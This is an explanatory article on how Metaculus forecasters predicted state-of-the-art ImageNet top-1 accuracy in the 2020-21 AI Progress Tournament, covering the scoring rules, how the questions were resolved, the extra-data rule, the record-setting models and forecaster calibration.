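# Metaculus forecasts of state-of-the-art ImageNet accuracy in the AI Progress Tournament

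## The tournament and its ImageNet questions

Forecasting AI Progress was a prize tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran between December 2020 and April 2021. Some of its questions concerned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers test image-recognition models. Metaculus asked what accuracy the best published model would reach by a given date, under the heading *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be at* (2020), followed by the date. For 14 June 2021, the forecasters' median answer was 86.6% and the result was 86.78%. For 14 January 2022, the median was 87% and the result was 88.3%, so accuracy exceeded the median forecast both times. Metaculus also asked about December 2024 and December 2026.

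### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

These questions are based on ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, according to Codesota's *ImageNet-1K*, a page in an online catalogue of benchmark results. A class is a kind of thing, such as one breed of dog, and each photograph has a single recorded label. A model learns from the training photographs. Researchers then run it on the validation photographs, which were not used in training, and count how often its answer matches the label.

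Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of photographs for which the model's first guess is the recorded label. Researchers have also used a more lenient measure, top-5 accuracy, which requires only that the label be among the model's five best guesses. For example, a photograph of a desk may show a screen, a keyboard and a mug, all of them classes in the collection, and a model that ranks the wrong one first can still be correct under top-5 accuracy. One percentage point is 500 photographs, so a model with a top-1 accuracy of 86.78% gets 43,390 of the 50,000 right.

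ImageNet accuracy became a standard measure because the photographs and labels stayed the same from year to year, so anyone could compare a new model with earlier ones using a single number. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, in *When does dough become a bagel?*, describe it as a barometer of progress in computer vision over a decade. Other researchers had by then proposed a better set of labels, but Byerly and colleagues note that the original labels remained the standard for comparing the best models, and that the website Papers with Code ranked those models by top-1 accuracy. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) compares machines with people by top-5 accuracy. It found that machines took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and three more to match a trained one, and that by 2020 they had improved for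 another five years. Forecasters in late 2020 therefore had a long public record to extrapolate from.

### Rounds, prizes and rules

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the forecasts from Metaculus in 2019 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Prieto counted 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. They covered benchmarks, computing hardware, numbers of research papers and economic indicators. The announcement, *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*, described the project as a proof of concept in which Metaculus would gather a large set of AI forecasts over many time-frames and work out how best to combine them. Anyone could enter, but Metaculus barred entrants from also competing on Hypermind, a second platform that ran the same questions in parallel.

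Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) divides the $50,000 in prize money into five pots. The Maximum Likelihood Round had a forecast horizon of about 6 months and paid $7,000. The Hill Climbing Round had a horizon of 12 months and paid $9,000, and the Deep Learning Round had a horizon of 24 months and paid $7,500. The largest pot, the $20,000 Bayes Prize, was for the five best forecasters across all three rounds, and $6,500 was for essays on the long-term future of AI. The rounds opened in December, January and February, and each accepted forecasts for two months. Metaculus' *Contests* lists 29 questions each for the Maximum Likelihood and Hill Climbing Rounds and 30 for the Deep Learning Round.

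To win a prize in a round, an entrant had to forecast every question in it. Metaculus also required at least three comments from anyone competing for the Hill Climbing or Deep Learning prizes. Because of the forecasting rule, entrants who wanted a prize could not pick only the subjects they knew, and someone with no interest in computer vision might still have to answer questions about ImageNet. Those who did not want a prize could answer as few questions as they liked. Of the 76 players Metaculus ranked in the Deep Learning Round, 25 had forecast 26 questions, the highest count on the list, and 30 had forecast only one.

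Metaculus called questions "out-of-sample" if they would resolve (receive an official answer) only after it had judged the tournament and paid the prizes. These questions did not affect rankings, but entrants had to answer them to qualify, because the organisers wanted to measure how accuracy changes as forecasts reach further ahead. An entrant who cared only about the money could therefore answer them carelessly and lose nothing. Metaculus at one point set the cut-off for prizes at about mid-February 2022, which would have excluded even the two-year questions in its Deep Learning Round. The ImageNet questions for December 2024 and December 2026 fall outside the prizes with or without that cut-off, which is a reason to trust the forecasts on them less.

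### Entering and scoring a forecast

A forecaster on a numeric question submits a whole probability distribution. Metaculus shows a curve over a range of possible values, and the forecaster uses sliders to set the curve's centre and width. The curve is a logistic distribution, a bell shape with slightly heavy tails. A forecaster who sees two separate possibilities, such as no new record or a large jump, can add more curves, up to five, and give each a weight. The height of the combined curve is a probability density (probability per percentage point), and the area under it between two values is the probability that the result falls between them. If an end of the range is open, the forecaster can also assign some probability to results beyond it. The range for June 2021 had an open upper end at 95%, and Metaculus shows that the forecasters together assigned a 0.3% probability to results above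 that.

Metaculus combined individual forecasts in two ways. The community prediction, shown on the public question pages, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus prediction, retired in November 2024, came from a model that weighted forecasters by their past performance and then made the result more extreme to correct for systematic human biases. Metaculus staff compared the two in 2023. On 88 numeric questions about AI, the community prediction had an average error score of 0.096 and the Metaculus prediction 0.103, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely. On 64 yes-or-no questions, scored by a different error measure, the Metaculus prediction did better, at 0.182 against 0.207. One of the analysts pointed to numeric AI questions on which the community was already overconfident, so making its forecast more extreme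 made it less accurate. Prieto's analysis of the tournament uses the Metaculus prediction as it stood when each question closed, so its figures differ slightly from those on the question pages.

The prizes depended on a points system that Metaculus replaced in November 2023. Part of a forecaster's points came from how well the forecast matched the result. The rest came from a comparison with the other forecasters on the same question, so a forecaster could do badly on a hard question and still earn points if the others did worse. In the formula Metaculus published for yes-or-no questions, the comparison is weighted in proportion to log(1 + n/20), where n is the number of forecasters, so beating a large crowd earns more points than beating a small one.

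Scores also depended on when a person started forecasting, because Metaculus averaged the score over the whole time a question was open and counted zero for the days before a person's first forecast. A forecast worth 40 points throughout earned all 40 if entered on the first day, but only 20 if entered halfway through. A forecast stood until its owner changed it, so the best plan was to start early and revise whenever new papers justified it.

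The basis of these points is the log score. For a numeric question it compares the density that a forecast gave to the actual result with the density of a flat distribution over the same range:

log score = log₂ (forecast's density at the result ÷ flat density)

Suppose a question allows results from 80% to 100%. The flat distribution spreads its probability over 20 percentage points, so its density is 0.05 everywhere. Ana puts 80% of her probability evenly between 86 and 90, a density of 0.2, and spreads the other 20% evenly over the rest of the range, a density of 0.0125. If the result is 87.4, her density there is four times the flat one, and her log score is +2. If the result is 85, her density is a quarter of the flat one, and she scores −2. Ben puts 95% of his probability evenly between 86.5 and 87 and spreads the rest evenly elsewhere. He scores about +5.2 if the result is 86.8, but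 about −4.3 if it is 87.4, which is 0.4 points above that range.

Ben's loss shows the risk of a very narrow forecast on a benchmark where records often move by fractions of a point. The log score depends only on the density at the actual result, so a near miss earns no credit unless the forecaster's curve also has some density at that result. The score is also proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by entering the distribution they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* now gives the formula with natural logarithms, which shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Metaculus also adds a thin flat layer to every curve to prevent extreme scores.

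### The questions on ImageNet top-1 accuracy

| Question number | Target date | Opened | Closing date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5898 | 14 June 2021 | 14 December 2020 | 13 February 2021 | 74 |
| 6183 | 14 January 2022 | about 14 January 2021 | about 13 March 2021 | 48 |
| 11419 | 14 December 2024 | 14 December 2020 | 12 December 2026 (whole group) | 78 (whole group) |
| 11419 | 14 December 2026 | 14 December 2020 | 12 December 2026 (whole group) | 78 (whole group) |

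The dates for question 6183 are inferred from its round. The Hill Climbing Round ran from 13 January to 15 March 2021, and another of its questions, Metaculus' Image Classification Performance Index question (2021), opened on 14 January and closed on 13 March. Forecasting thus stopped four months before the target date on the June 2021 question and about ten months before it on the January 2022 question. Forecasters could not update on research published in between, even though it could change the result.

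Metaculus' *What will be the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet* (2020) covers both December dates on one page, with one closing date and one count of forecasters. The page's question number is far higher than that of question 5898, although both opened on the same day. Metaculus probably first posted the dates as separate questions and merged them later, as it has done with other related questions.

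Metaculus appears to have asked no top-1 question for February 2023, the target date of the Deep Learning Round's benchmark questions. It did ask about other image benchmarks for that month, including COCO (2021), which tests locating objects in photographs, and miniImageNet, which tests recognising a new class from a single example. It also asked about Cityscapes and PASCAL-Context, which both test dividing a picture into labelled regions, and again about its own Image Classification Performance Index. Prieto found that 69 of the tournament's questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Of these, 23 looked about two years ahead, and none was about ImageNet top-1 accuracy. This doesn't quite prove that there was no such question, because the round had 30 questions and Prieto's set would omit any that Metaculus could not resolve unambiguously. Most likely, though, Metaculus never asked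 one, which leaves a gap of almost three years between the January 2022 question and the next target date, in December 2024.

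## How the results were determined

Metaculus took its answers from accuracy scores that researchers had published, which it most likely found on the website Papers with Code. Neither answer was the highest ImageNet accuracy of its time, because models trained on far more data had already passed 90%. Metaculus may have excluded those models, which would explain both figures.

### From a paper to an official answer

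Researchers reported their model's top-1 accuracy in a paper, and someone then added the score to the ImageNet leaderboard on Papers with Code. After the target date, Metaculus found the highest score that met the question's rules and entered it as the official answer. The June 2021 question resolved on 15 June, one day after the target date, so scores added to the leaderboard after it resolved did not count.

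The role of Papers with Code is a fairly safe inference. The first answer, 86.78%, matches the leaderboard to the second decimal, whereas the abstract of the paper reporting that score rounds it to 86.8%. Prieto also checked several answers against Papers with Code when reviewing the tournament's other benchmark questions.

CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) likens the site to Wikipedia. Papers With Code was a wiki that linked papers to their code and kept a leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and measure, such as image classification, ImageNet and top-1 accuracy. Users could add scores, including those from their own papers. According to Coursera's *papers with code*, Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. Adding scores was voluntary, so "state of the art" in practice meant the best result that someone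 had added.

### The extra-data rule

In mid-2021 a model with 86.78% accuracy was far below the top of the leaderboard. *The Current State of the Art in Deep Learning for Image Classification*, by Byerly, Kalganova and Ott, reviews the leaderboard's 40 highest scores from a little later that year, and this model ranked 29th. Meta Pseudo Labels had 90.2% and Google's scaled vision transformer had 90.45%.

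Both of these models learned from large numbers of images outside ImageNet-1K. In Meta Pseudo Labels, a "teacher" network predicts labels for 300 million unlabelled images, and a "student" network learns from those predictions. The teacher then adjusts its predictions according to how well the student does on images with real labels. The other model, a vision transformer, cuts an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. Google's researchers trained it on three billion images, more than 2,000 times as many as in ImageNet-1K's training set.

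The answer was probably lower because Metaculus excluded models with extra training data. The leaderboard supports this. Byerly and colleagues list the number of extra images for every model, and 26 of the 28 entries above the 86.78% model used between 14 million and 3 billion. The other two were versions of a model called VOLO, which reached 87.1% without extra images. But OpenCodePapers, a website with a surviving copy of the leaderboard, dates the VOLO paper to 24 June 2021, ten days after the target date.

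The forecasts also suggest that models trained on extra data did not count. Noisy Student, a model that used 300 million extra images, reached 88.4% accuracy in a paper from November 2019, more than a year before the tournament opened. If such models had counted, state-of-the-art accuracy in June 2021 could not have been as low as the median forecast of 86.6%, because the record was already higher.

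Metaculus wrote the same restriction into the titles of some related questions. The title of its miniImageNet question for December 2026 specifies the best accuracy Metaculus can find "amongst models not trained on extra data". The titles of the February 2023 questions on Cityscapes and PASCAL-Context contain the same words, while the title of the COCO question for that month specifies all models. The ImageNet titles contain neither phrase, so the rule was probably in the fine print. The January 2022 question on WikiText-103, a test of language modelling, is a precedent. Prieto notes that its fine print restricted how models could be trained, and that this confused people because Papers with Code also listed models that broke the restriction.

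There is a good argument for such a rule. The two largest image collections on Byerly and colleagues' list were private, and they estimate that training the top model would have cost an outsider more than $300,000 in computing. Excluding extra data keeps the comparison to what researchers can do with the same 1.28 million photographs. It also changes the answers a great deal:

| Target date | Official answer | Likely answer with extra data allowed | Difference |
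|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2021 | 86.78% | 90.45% (scaled vision transformer) | 3.67 points |
| 14 January 2022 | 88.3% | 90.88% (CoAtNet) | 2.58 points |

CoAtNet, another Google model, combines a transformer with convolution, the older technique of sliding small filters across an image. It was also trained on three billion extra images.

The alternative answer for June 2021 is uncertain because several papers came out just before the target date. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet real* dates the scaled vision transformer to 8 June. If nobody had entered its score on the leaderboard by 14 June, the answer would have been Meta Pseudo Labels' 90.2%. The CoAtNet paper came out on 9 June, and the answer could have been 90.88% if the first version already contained that score and someone entered it by 14 June. The figure for January 2022 is more certain. Byerly and colleagues'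 list includes CoAtNet's 90.88% but not the 90.05% of Florence, a model from a paper of 22 November 2021, so the CoAtNet score was probably on the leaderboard by then.

The record that forecasters were predicting, which excluded results that used extra data, rose by 1.5 points between the two target dates. It would have risen by only about 0.4 points if extra data had been allowed.

### The models behind 86.78% and 88.3%

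The model that scored 86.78% was an NFNet-F5, a convolutional network with 377 million parameters (adjustable numbers). In *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021) changed how it was trained but not its design. Researchers usually train a network on randomly altered copies of the photographs, for example mirrored or cropped ones, so that it learns to ignore such changes. They normally draw one altered copy of a photograph at a time, but Fort and colleagues drew 16 and averaged the error over them.

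They argue that the alterations help the network, but that using a single random copy adds noise to the training, which averaging over several copies reduces. In one test on a smaller network, accuracy on ImageNet was 78.6% with eight copies and at best 77.3% with one. They also trained the large network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions whose error stays low when the parameters change slightly. An NFNet-F5 trained with this method but without the repeated copies had 86.3% on the leaderboard, so the gain was about half a point, or some 240 photographs.

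The model with 88.3% accuracy was almost certainly PeCo. In *PeCo*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2021) first trained a vision transformer without labels, by hiding parts of each picture and having the model predict what was missing. The model predicted codes for the missing parts rather than their pixels. The codes came from a codebook, a fixed list of 8,192 entries that each stand for a kind of image fragment. They then trained the model on the labels in the usual way.

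An earlier method, BEiT, used a codebook that other researchers had built by comparing pictures pixel by pixel. Such comparisons often disagree with human judgement. For example, blurring a picture changes its appearance a lot but its pixels only a little, while a slight shift changes the pixels a lot but is hard to notice. Dong and colleagues added a second comparison, based on how another neural network represents the pictures, so that fragments that look alike would get similar codes. With a mid-sized model, this gave 84.5%, 1.3 points better than BEiT after the same amount of pre-training. The 88.3% came from a larger model using images 448 pixels wide, which scored 87.5% at 224 pixels.

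Dong and colleagues describe 88.3% as the best accuracy for any method that used only ImageNet-1K data, which fits the inferred rule. It is slightly uncertain whether they had reported this score by the January 2022 deadline. OpenCodePapers lists the paper under 24 November 2021, but the researchers later revised it, and the leaderboard date does not show which version first contained the score. Still, no other entry with 88.3% is dated before the deadline.

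### What can go wrong with a leaderboard

OpenCodePapers' copy is missing some scores. It includes several weaker versions of CoAtNet but not the one that scored 90.88%, and it lacks the vision transformer that scored 90.45%. Reconstructing the overall record for January 2022 from that copy would give 90.2%, about 0.7 points too low.

A leaderboard can also fall out of date without anyone noticing. Metaculus resolved its miniImageNet question for December 2024 at 86.11%, the same figure as for February 2023. Perhaps nobody improved on that score in those 22 months, or perhaps people lost interest in the benchmark and stopped entering results.

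Errors about extra data are more serious for these questions, because one wrong flag could move the answer by more than three points. Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on ImageNet*, a page that volunteers built from the old site's archive, has a column for extra data. Meta Pseudo Labels, which used 300 million extra images, is marked "No" in that column, and so is BiT-L, which Byerly and colleagues list with 14 million. This table covers top-5 accuracy, and the flags on the original top-1 leaderboard may have been better. But someone who relied on flags like these in June 2021 would have entered 90.2% as the answer.

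In some cases the right flag is unclear. Byerly and colleagues list BEiT, at 86.3%, as using no additional data, but Dong and colleagues point out that its codebook came from a system trained on 250 million images. The classifier never saw those images, but it learned from codes that depended on them. BEiT's score was too low to affect either answer, but a similar model at the top of the leaderboard would have forced Metaculus to decide what counts as extra data.

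The correct figure can be hard to identify even in the original papers. In *Automatically Extracting Scientific Metrics with LLMs*, Duan and Guerzhoy collected 200 ImageNet papers, recorded the top-1 accuracy in each by hand and tested how well automatic methods could find it. The methods tended to fail when a paper gave its score only in a table, did not make clear which dataset the score was for, or gave no top-1 figure. Datasets are easy to confuse. For example, the scaled vision transformer scored 90.45% on the original ImageNet labels and 90.81% on ReaL, a revised set of labels for the same photographs, and a careless reader could take either number as its ImageNet accuracy.

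Mistakes can also arise after the leaderboard stage. For the Image Classification Performance Index, Metaculus (2020) gives 118.29 for June 2021, but Prieto's analysis uses 120.87. For January 2022, Metaculus gives 121.13 and Prieto 123.71. The gap is 2.58 both times, which suggests that someone revised one input to the index rather than misread two separate numbers. Prieto also could not reconcile the June 2021 answer for Cityscapes with Papers with Code. Metaculus and Prieto give the same answers for the two ImageNet questions.

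### The closure of Papers with Code

Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut it down in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* dates the public shutdown to around 24 or 25 July. Meta does not appear to have explained the decision. The web address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which has no comparable leaderboards on that list.

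The data survive in a public archive on the code-sharing site GitHub, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The archive covers papers, datasets, methods and evaluation results. CodeSOTA recommends it for historical research and offers its own leaderboards for current records, so it has an interest in presenting the archive as out of date. That description is accurate, though, because nobody adds new scores to the archive.

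The leaderboard's closure should have little effect on the December 2024 question, because the target date was seven months earlier and the archive should include most of the relevant scores. The December 2026 question is harder to resolve because Metaculus has scheduled its resolution for 13 December 2026, almost 17 months after the leaderboard closed. The archive provides a minimum, since a record never goes down, but any improvement since July 2025 has to be found in another source.

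A new leaderboard may not be enough. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, nielz_r, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, describes trying to rebuild the site by using AI agents to extract scores from papers and checking the results personally. So far the project covers only prominent papers already known to hold records. That would work for finding the highest accuracy overall, but it could easily have missed the model that settled the June 2021 question, which was 29th on Byerly and colleagues' list.

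Metaculus would also have to decide whether the extra-data rule applies to the December questions. The questions' shared title does not mention the rule, and the median forecasts, 91.9% for 2024 and 93.7% for 2026, are closer to the records of models with extra data than to PeCo's 88.3%. Some forecasters may therefore have assumed that every model counts.

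## The forecasts for June 2021 and January 2022

The record exceeded the median forecast by 0.25 points in June 2021 and by 1.4 points in January 2022. The table gives the Metaculus prediction when each question closed, as recorded by Prieto, and the community median from the question pages. Forecasters gave a 25% chance each to results below the lower quartile and results above the upper quartile.

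| | 14 June 2021 | 14 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 86.46% | 86.53% |
| Median | 86.53% | 86.91% |
| Upper quartile | 86.64% | 87.58% |
| Community median | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| Result | 86.78% | 88.30% |
| Percentile of the result | 83rd | 92nd |
| Log score | 0.78 | −1.14 |
| Density at the result, as a multiple of the flat density | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| Forecasters | 74 | 48 |
| Forecasts entered | 291 | 168 |

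Each multiple is 2 raised to the power of the log score above it, so 0.78 gives about 1.7 and −1.14 gives about 0.45. For January 2022, a forecast that spread probability evenly over the whole range would have given the actual result more than twice the density that Metaculus did.

The June 2021 score is low for a forecast that missed by only a quarter of a percentage point, because the forecast was very narrow. It put half its probability in a band 0.18 points wide, an average density of about 2.8 per point. The question's range ran up to 95% and was at least 8.5 points wide, so a uniform forecast would have had a density of at most 0.12, and the actual forecast's density at the result was at most about 0.2. Its density therefore fell by over 90% within a quarter of a point.

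The community prediction was wider than the Metaculus prediction. Its quartiles were 86.46% and 87.05%, and the June result fell between them. The Metaculus prediction had nearly the same median, but its upper quartile was 0.4 points lower. The method used for the Metaculus prediction makes forecasts more extreme, which probably made this one less accurate.

### Expected and actual gains

*High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, published in February 2021, introduced the NFNet family of networks and reported 86.5% accuracy for the largest version, a new record without extra data. The previous record, from a 2020 paper, was slightly below 86%. The first question closed on 13 February, so forecasters had at most 12 days to react to the NFNet paper. They evidently did, because the median forecast was 86.53%, just above the new record.

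The median for June 2021 implied a gain of only 0.03 points in four months, or 15 photographs out of 50,000. The actual gain was 0.28 points, or 140 photographs. The ratio between these gains means little because the NFNet figure is rounded to one decimal, but the forecast was clearly close to no change.

The forecast also had more than a quarter of its probability below the existing record of 86.5%, even though a record cannot fall. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts after the NFNet paper, and others may have doubted that its score would count. The entry tool probably contributed too, because a single logistic curve is symmetrical, so a forecaster who centres one on the current record puts half the probability on impossible results.

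The record was probably still 86.5% when the second question closed in mid-March. If so, the median forecast was for a gain of 0.41 points by January 2022, and the actual gain was 1.8 points, more than four times as much. The best model's errors on the 50,000 photographs fell from about 6,750 to 5,850, compared with about 6,545 under the median forecast. Forecasters had some reason to be cautious, because the record had risen only slightly more than half a point since the 2020 paper.

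Prieto lists a horizon of 373 days for the January question, but its target date was only 307 days, or about ten months, after it closed. The question closed on 13 March 2021, and 373 days later is 21 March 2022, which is probably when Metaculus entered the answer. The delay left two months in which a score added to a paper after the deadline could have been counted by mistake.

### The tournament's other questions

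In the July 2023 analysis, Prieto calculated the percentile of the forecast at which the result fell for each of the tournament's 69 resolved questions. For measures where lower is better, such as a language model's perplexity (how badly it predicts real text), Prieto reversed the scale so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than forecast. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

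Taken together, the 69 percentiles were consistent with an even spread, so Prieto found no overall bias. Split by category, though, they show that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in numbers of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but not by a statistically significant amount. A count of the individual results gives the same picture:

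| Category | Resolved questions | Results above the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 22 |
| Numbers of papers | 17 | 2 |
| Computing hardware | 10 | 2 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 |

The forecasts thus show no overall bias because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Prieto suggests that AI may advance surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind, but also doubts that the other categories measure AI progress well. Many of the supercomputers in the hardware questions run numerical simulations rather than AI. The largest error was on graphics processors, for which forecasters expected a performance-per-dollar score of about 69 in January 2022 and the result was 23. Prieto attributes this to shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, neither of which is much evidence about AI progress.

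Among the 32 benchmark results, the January 2022 ImageNet result had the sixth-highest percentile in its forecast, and the June 2021 result had the thirteenth-highest. Neither was exceptional, since 15 of the 32 results fell in the top quarter of their forecasts, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight. Ten of those 15 were for image benchmarks.

The count of 22 is slightly high because it includes two borderline results at the 51st percentile. One equals the median to two decimals, and the other is just below it. A fair coin gives at least 22 heads in 32 tosses about 2.5% of the time. Leaving out the tie and counting the other borderline result as a miss gives 20 out of 31, which a fair coin would match or beat about 7.5% of the time.

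Even those probabilities overstate the evidence, because the questions are not independent. The 32 questions cover only 13 benchmarks, most at two or three dates, and two of the 13 are indices that combine other scores. A record set before June 2021 also counts towards January 2022; the first 0.28 points of ImageNet's 1.8-point gain, for example, counted towards both. A better image-recognition network often improves object detection and segmentation too, so a single good year for computer vision could have produced many of the misses.

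### Anchoring on the current record

Prieto's notes on individual questions suggest that forecasters anchored on the current record and moved closer to predicting no change as weeks passed without a new result. On COCO, the object-detection benchmark, the median forecast for June 2021 was 57.36, with half the probability between 57.32 and 57.61. A paper that beat the record came out about a month after the question closed, and the result, 58.70, was at the 97th percentile of the forecast. Prieto looked at a chart of past records and saw nothing unusual about the jump. The notes describe a similar miss on PASCAL-Context, where the new result fit the trend of several years.

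The timing was similar to ImageNet's in a third case, the language-modelling benchmark One Billion Word. Researchers beat its record a few days before the January 2022 question closed. The Metaculus prediction then formed a narrow peak around the new figure, as if forecasters expected no further improvement for months. The median forecast was a perplexity of 21.46, and the result was 20.25.

The results by target date also fit this explanation. For June 2021, nine of 11 benchmark results were above the 50th percentile, and the average percentile was 77. For January 2022, seven of ten were above it, and the average was 65. For February 2023, six of 11 were above it, and the average was 47. Forecasters were most likely to underestimate progress when the target date was close, which is also when "no change" seems most plausible. Over two years they allowed for more progress, but some benchmarks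 stalled. The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, was 90.94 on all three dates.

However, predicting no change can be sensible. If a record has a better than even chance of standing for four months, a forecaster's median should be the current record, and the result can only match or exceed it. Counting results above and below the median will then make the forecasts look too low, even if they are perfectly calibrated.

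The log score also rewards this kind of forecast. On WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, forecasters concentrated on the existing record, the record held, and the Metaculus prediction scored 5.94, about 60 times the flat density. The failed forecast on COCO scored −2.61, about a sixth of the flat density. If a wide forecast would score 1 whether or not the record moved, then given these two scores, a narrow forecast has a higher expected score if the record has more than about a 42% chance of standing.

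The extreme results are better evidence of error than the medians. A calibrated forecaster should see a result at or above the 95th percentile about one time in 20, but this happened on four of the 11 benchmark questions for June 2021. The four are related, since they all concern images, and the official answer for one of them, Cityscapes, is doubtful. Still, forecasters seem to have rightly treated "no change" as likely but given too little probability to an ordinary improvement.

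### Disputes over accuracy

Across all 69 questions, the average log score was 0.701, which corresponds to 1.6 times the flat density. About 70% of the forecasts had a positive score. The average for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or 4.5 times the flat density. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance and had done worse than usual despite the prize money.

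Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, questioned these comparisons in comments on the analysis in August 2023. One objection was that even a perfect forecast doesn't always beat a flat one. For the sum of two dice, a flat forecast gives each total a 1 in 11 chance. The correct probabilities of 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 are all lower than that, and those totals come up a third of the time. A perfect forecaster would have a positive score on only two-thirds of rolls, so 70% is not obviously poor. Prieto had assumed that a flat distribution was the best baseline available for these questions, and replied that anyone with better prior information should use that instead. A flat distribution over the whole range is too weak a baseline for ImageNet, because everyone knew the current record and knew that it could not fall. Losing to it in January 2022 was therefore a bad result.

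Mühlbacher also argued that the comparison with the site's average was unfair. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Forecasts made shortly before the answer is known score better. Mühlbacher proposed averaging the scores over the time each question was open. Prieto accepted that the delay between closing and resolution was an important caveat if most Metaculus questions resolve soon after closing.

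Prieto found no relationship between a question's log score and the time from close to resolution. But the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.002 to 0.002 per day, or about 0.7 in either direction over a year. That is as large as the average score, so a substantial effect is still possible. These times are also unreliable if, as with ImageNet, some are measured to the day Metaculus entered an answer.

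Mühlbacher mainly asked whether the underestimation of benchmarks was a statistical artefact or a lasting bias. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but expected forecasters to have learned from it. Metaculus then opened a question on the average percentile at which future AI benchmark results would fall in its community prediction. An average near 0.5 would suggest no bias, while a higher average would suggest that forecasters were still underestimating progress. This is a better test than re-examining the old questions, because the bias was known before the new results came in.

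### Other forecasts of AI progress

Earlier Metaculus questions do not show the same bias. In a July 2021 analysis cited by Metaculus, the forecaster Charles Dillon found weak evidence that the community had expected *more* AI progress than occurred. On 16 numeric questions, eight results showed faster progress than forecast and eight slower, but only two were in the middle half of the forecast, where about eight should have been, so the forecasts were too narrow in both directions. Prieto also examined 34 questions from a smaller Metaculus project of late 2019 and early 2020, whose participants were leading forecasters and AI safety experts. Their forecasts showed no bias, and the average log score on the 11 numeric questions was 1.77, well above the tournament's.

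Comparing Hypermind's forecasts with those on Metaculus could in principle help separate the effects of the questions from those of the Metaculus crowd. Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind $121,124 to collaborate on the tournament, which included questions about benchmarks, but Prieto's analysis doesn't include Hypermind's forecasts. Hypermind's record elsewhere is mixed. In *AI forecasting two years in*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts for June 2023 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Hypermind's range for MATH contained the result, but its forecast for MMLU was far too low. Steinhardt's own forecasts did better, with the results falling at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

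Later reviews mostly find that forecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave probabilities of 9.3% and 7.2% to the progress that occurred on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, while experts in the field gave 21.4% and 25%. Across all subjects, from AI to climate, individual participants did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. On ImageNet, the Metaculus median did slightly better than a prediction of no change, with errors of 0.25 and 1.39 percentage points against 0.28 and 1.8.

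The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* came much closer with their predictions for the end of 2025. Their medians were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where they expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests computer use. On SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, they were about seven points too high. Some had reasoned that scores would soon reach the benchmark's practical ceiling of around 90%. However, these forecasters were unusually bullish about AI progress, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

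Forecasts for 2026 were again too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd was unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

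## Saturation and the longer-range forecasts

As accuracy approaches 100%, each percentage point gained removes a larger share of the remaining errors. Going from 60% to 61% removes one error in 40, while going from 90% to 91% removes one in ten. Comparing error rates (100% minus accuracy) accounts for this. For January 2022, the median forecast implied an error rate of 13.09%, and the actual rate was 11.7%, about 11% lower. For June 2021, the implied rate was 13.47% and the actual rate was 13.22%, about 2% lower.

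Forecasters expected the error rate to fall by 3% between the close of forecasting on the January 2022 question and its target date, but it fell by 13%.

Even error rates understate progress if some errors are unavoidable. If 5 of those percentage points came from bad labels that no model could predict, the avoidable error in January 2022 would have been 6.7% against a forecast of 8.09%, or 17% lower. The relative size of the miss therefore depends partly on how good ImageNet's labels are.

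### What limits top-1 accuracy

ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of a class and then asked people whether that class was present. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff et al., 2020) traces several problems to this method. People judged one label at a time, so they could accept a plausible label when another class fitted better. For example, one school bus is labelled "passenger car". Many photographs also show several objects, but only one label counts as correct. Some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

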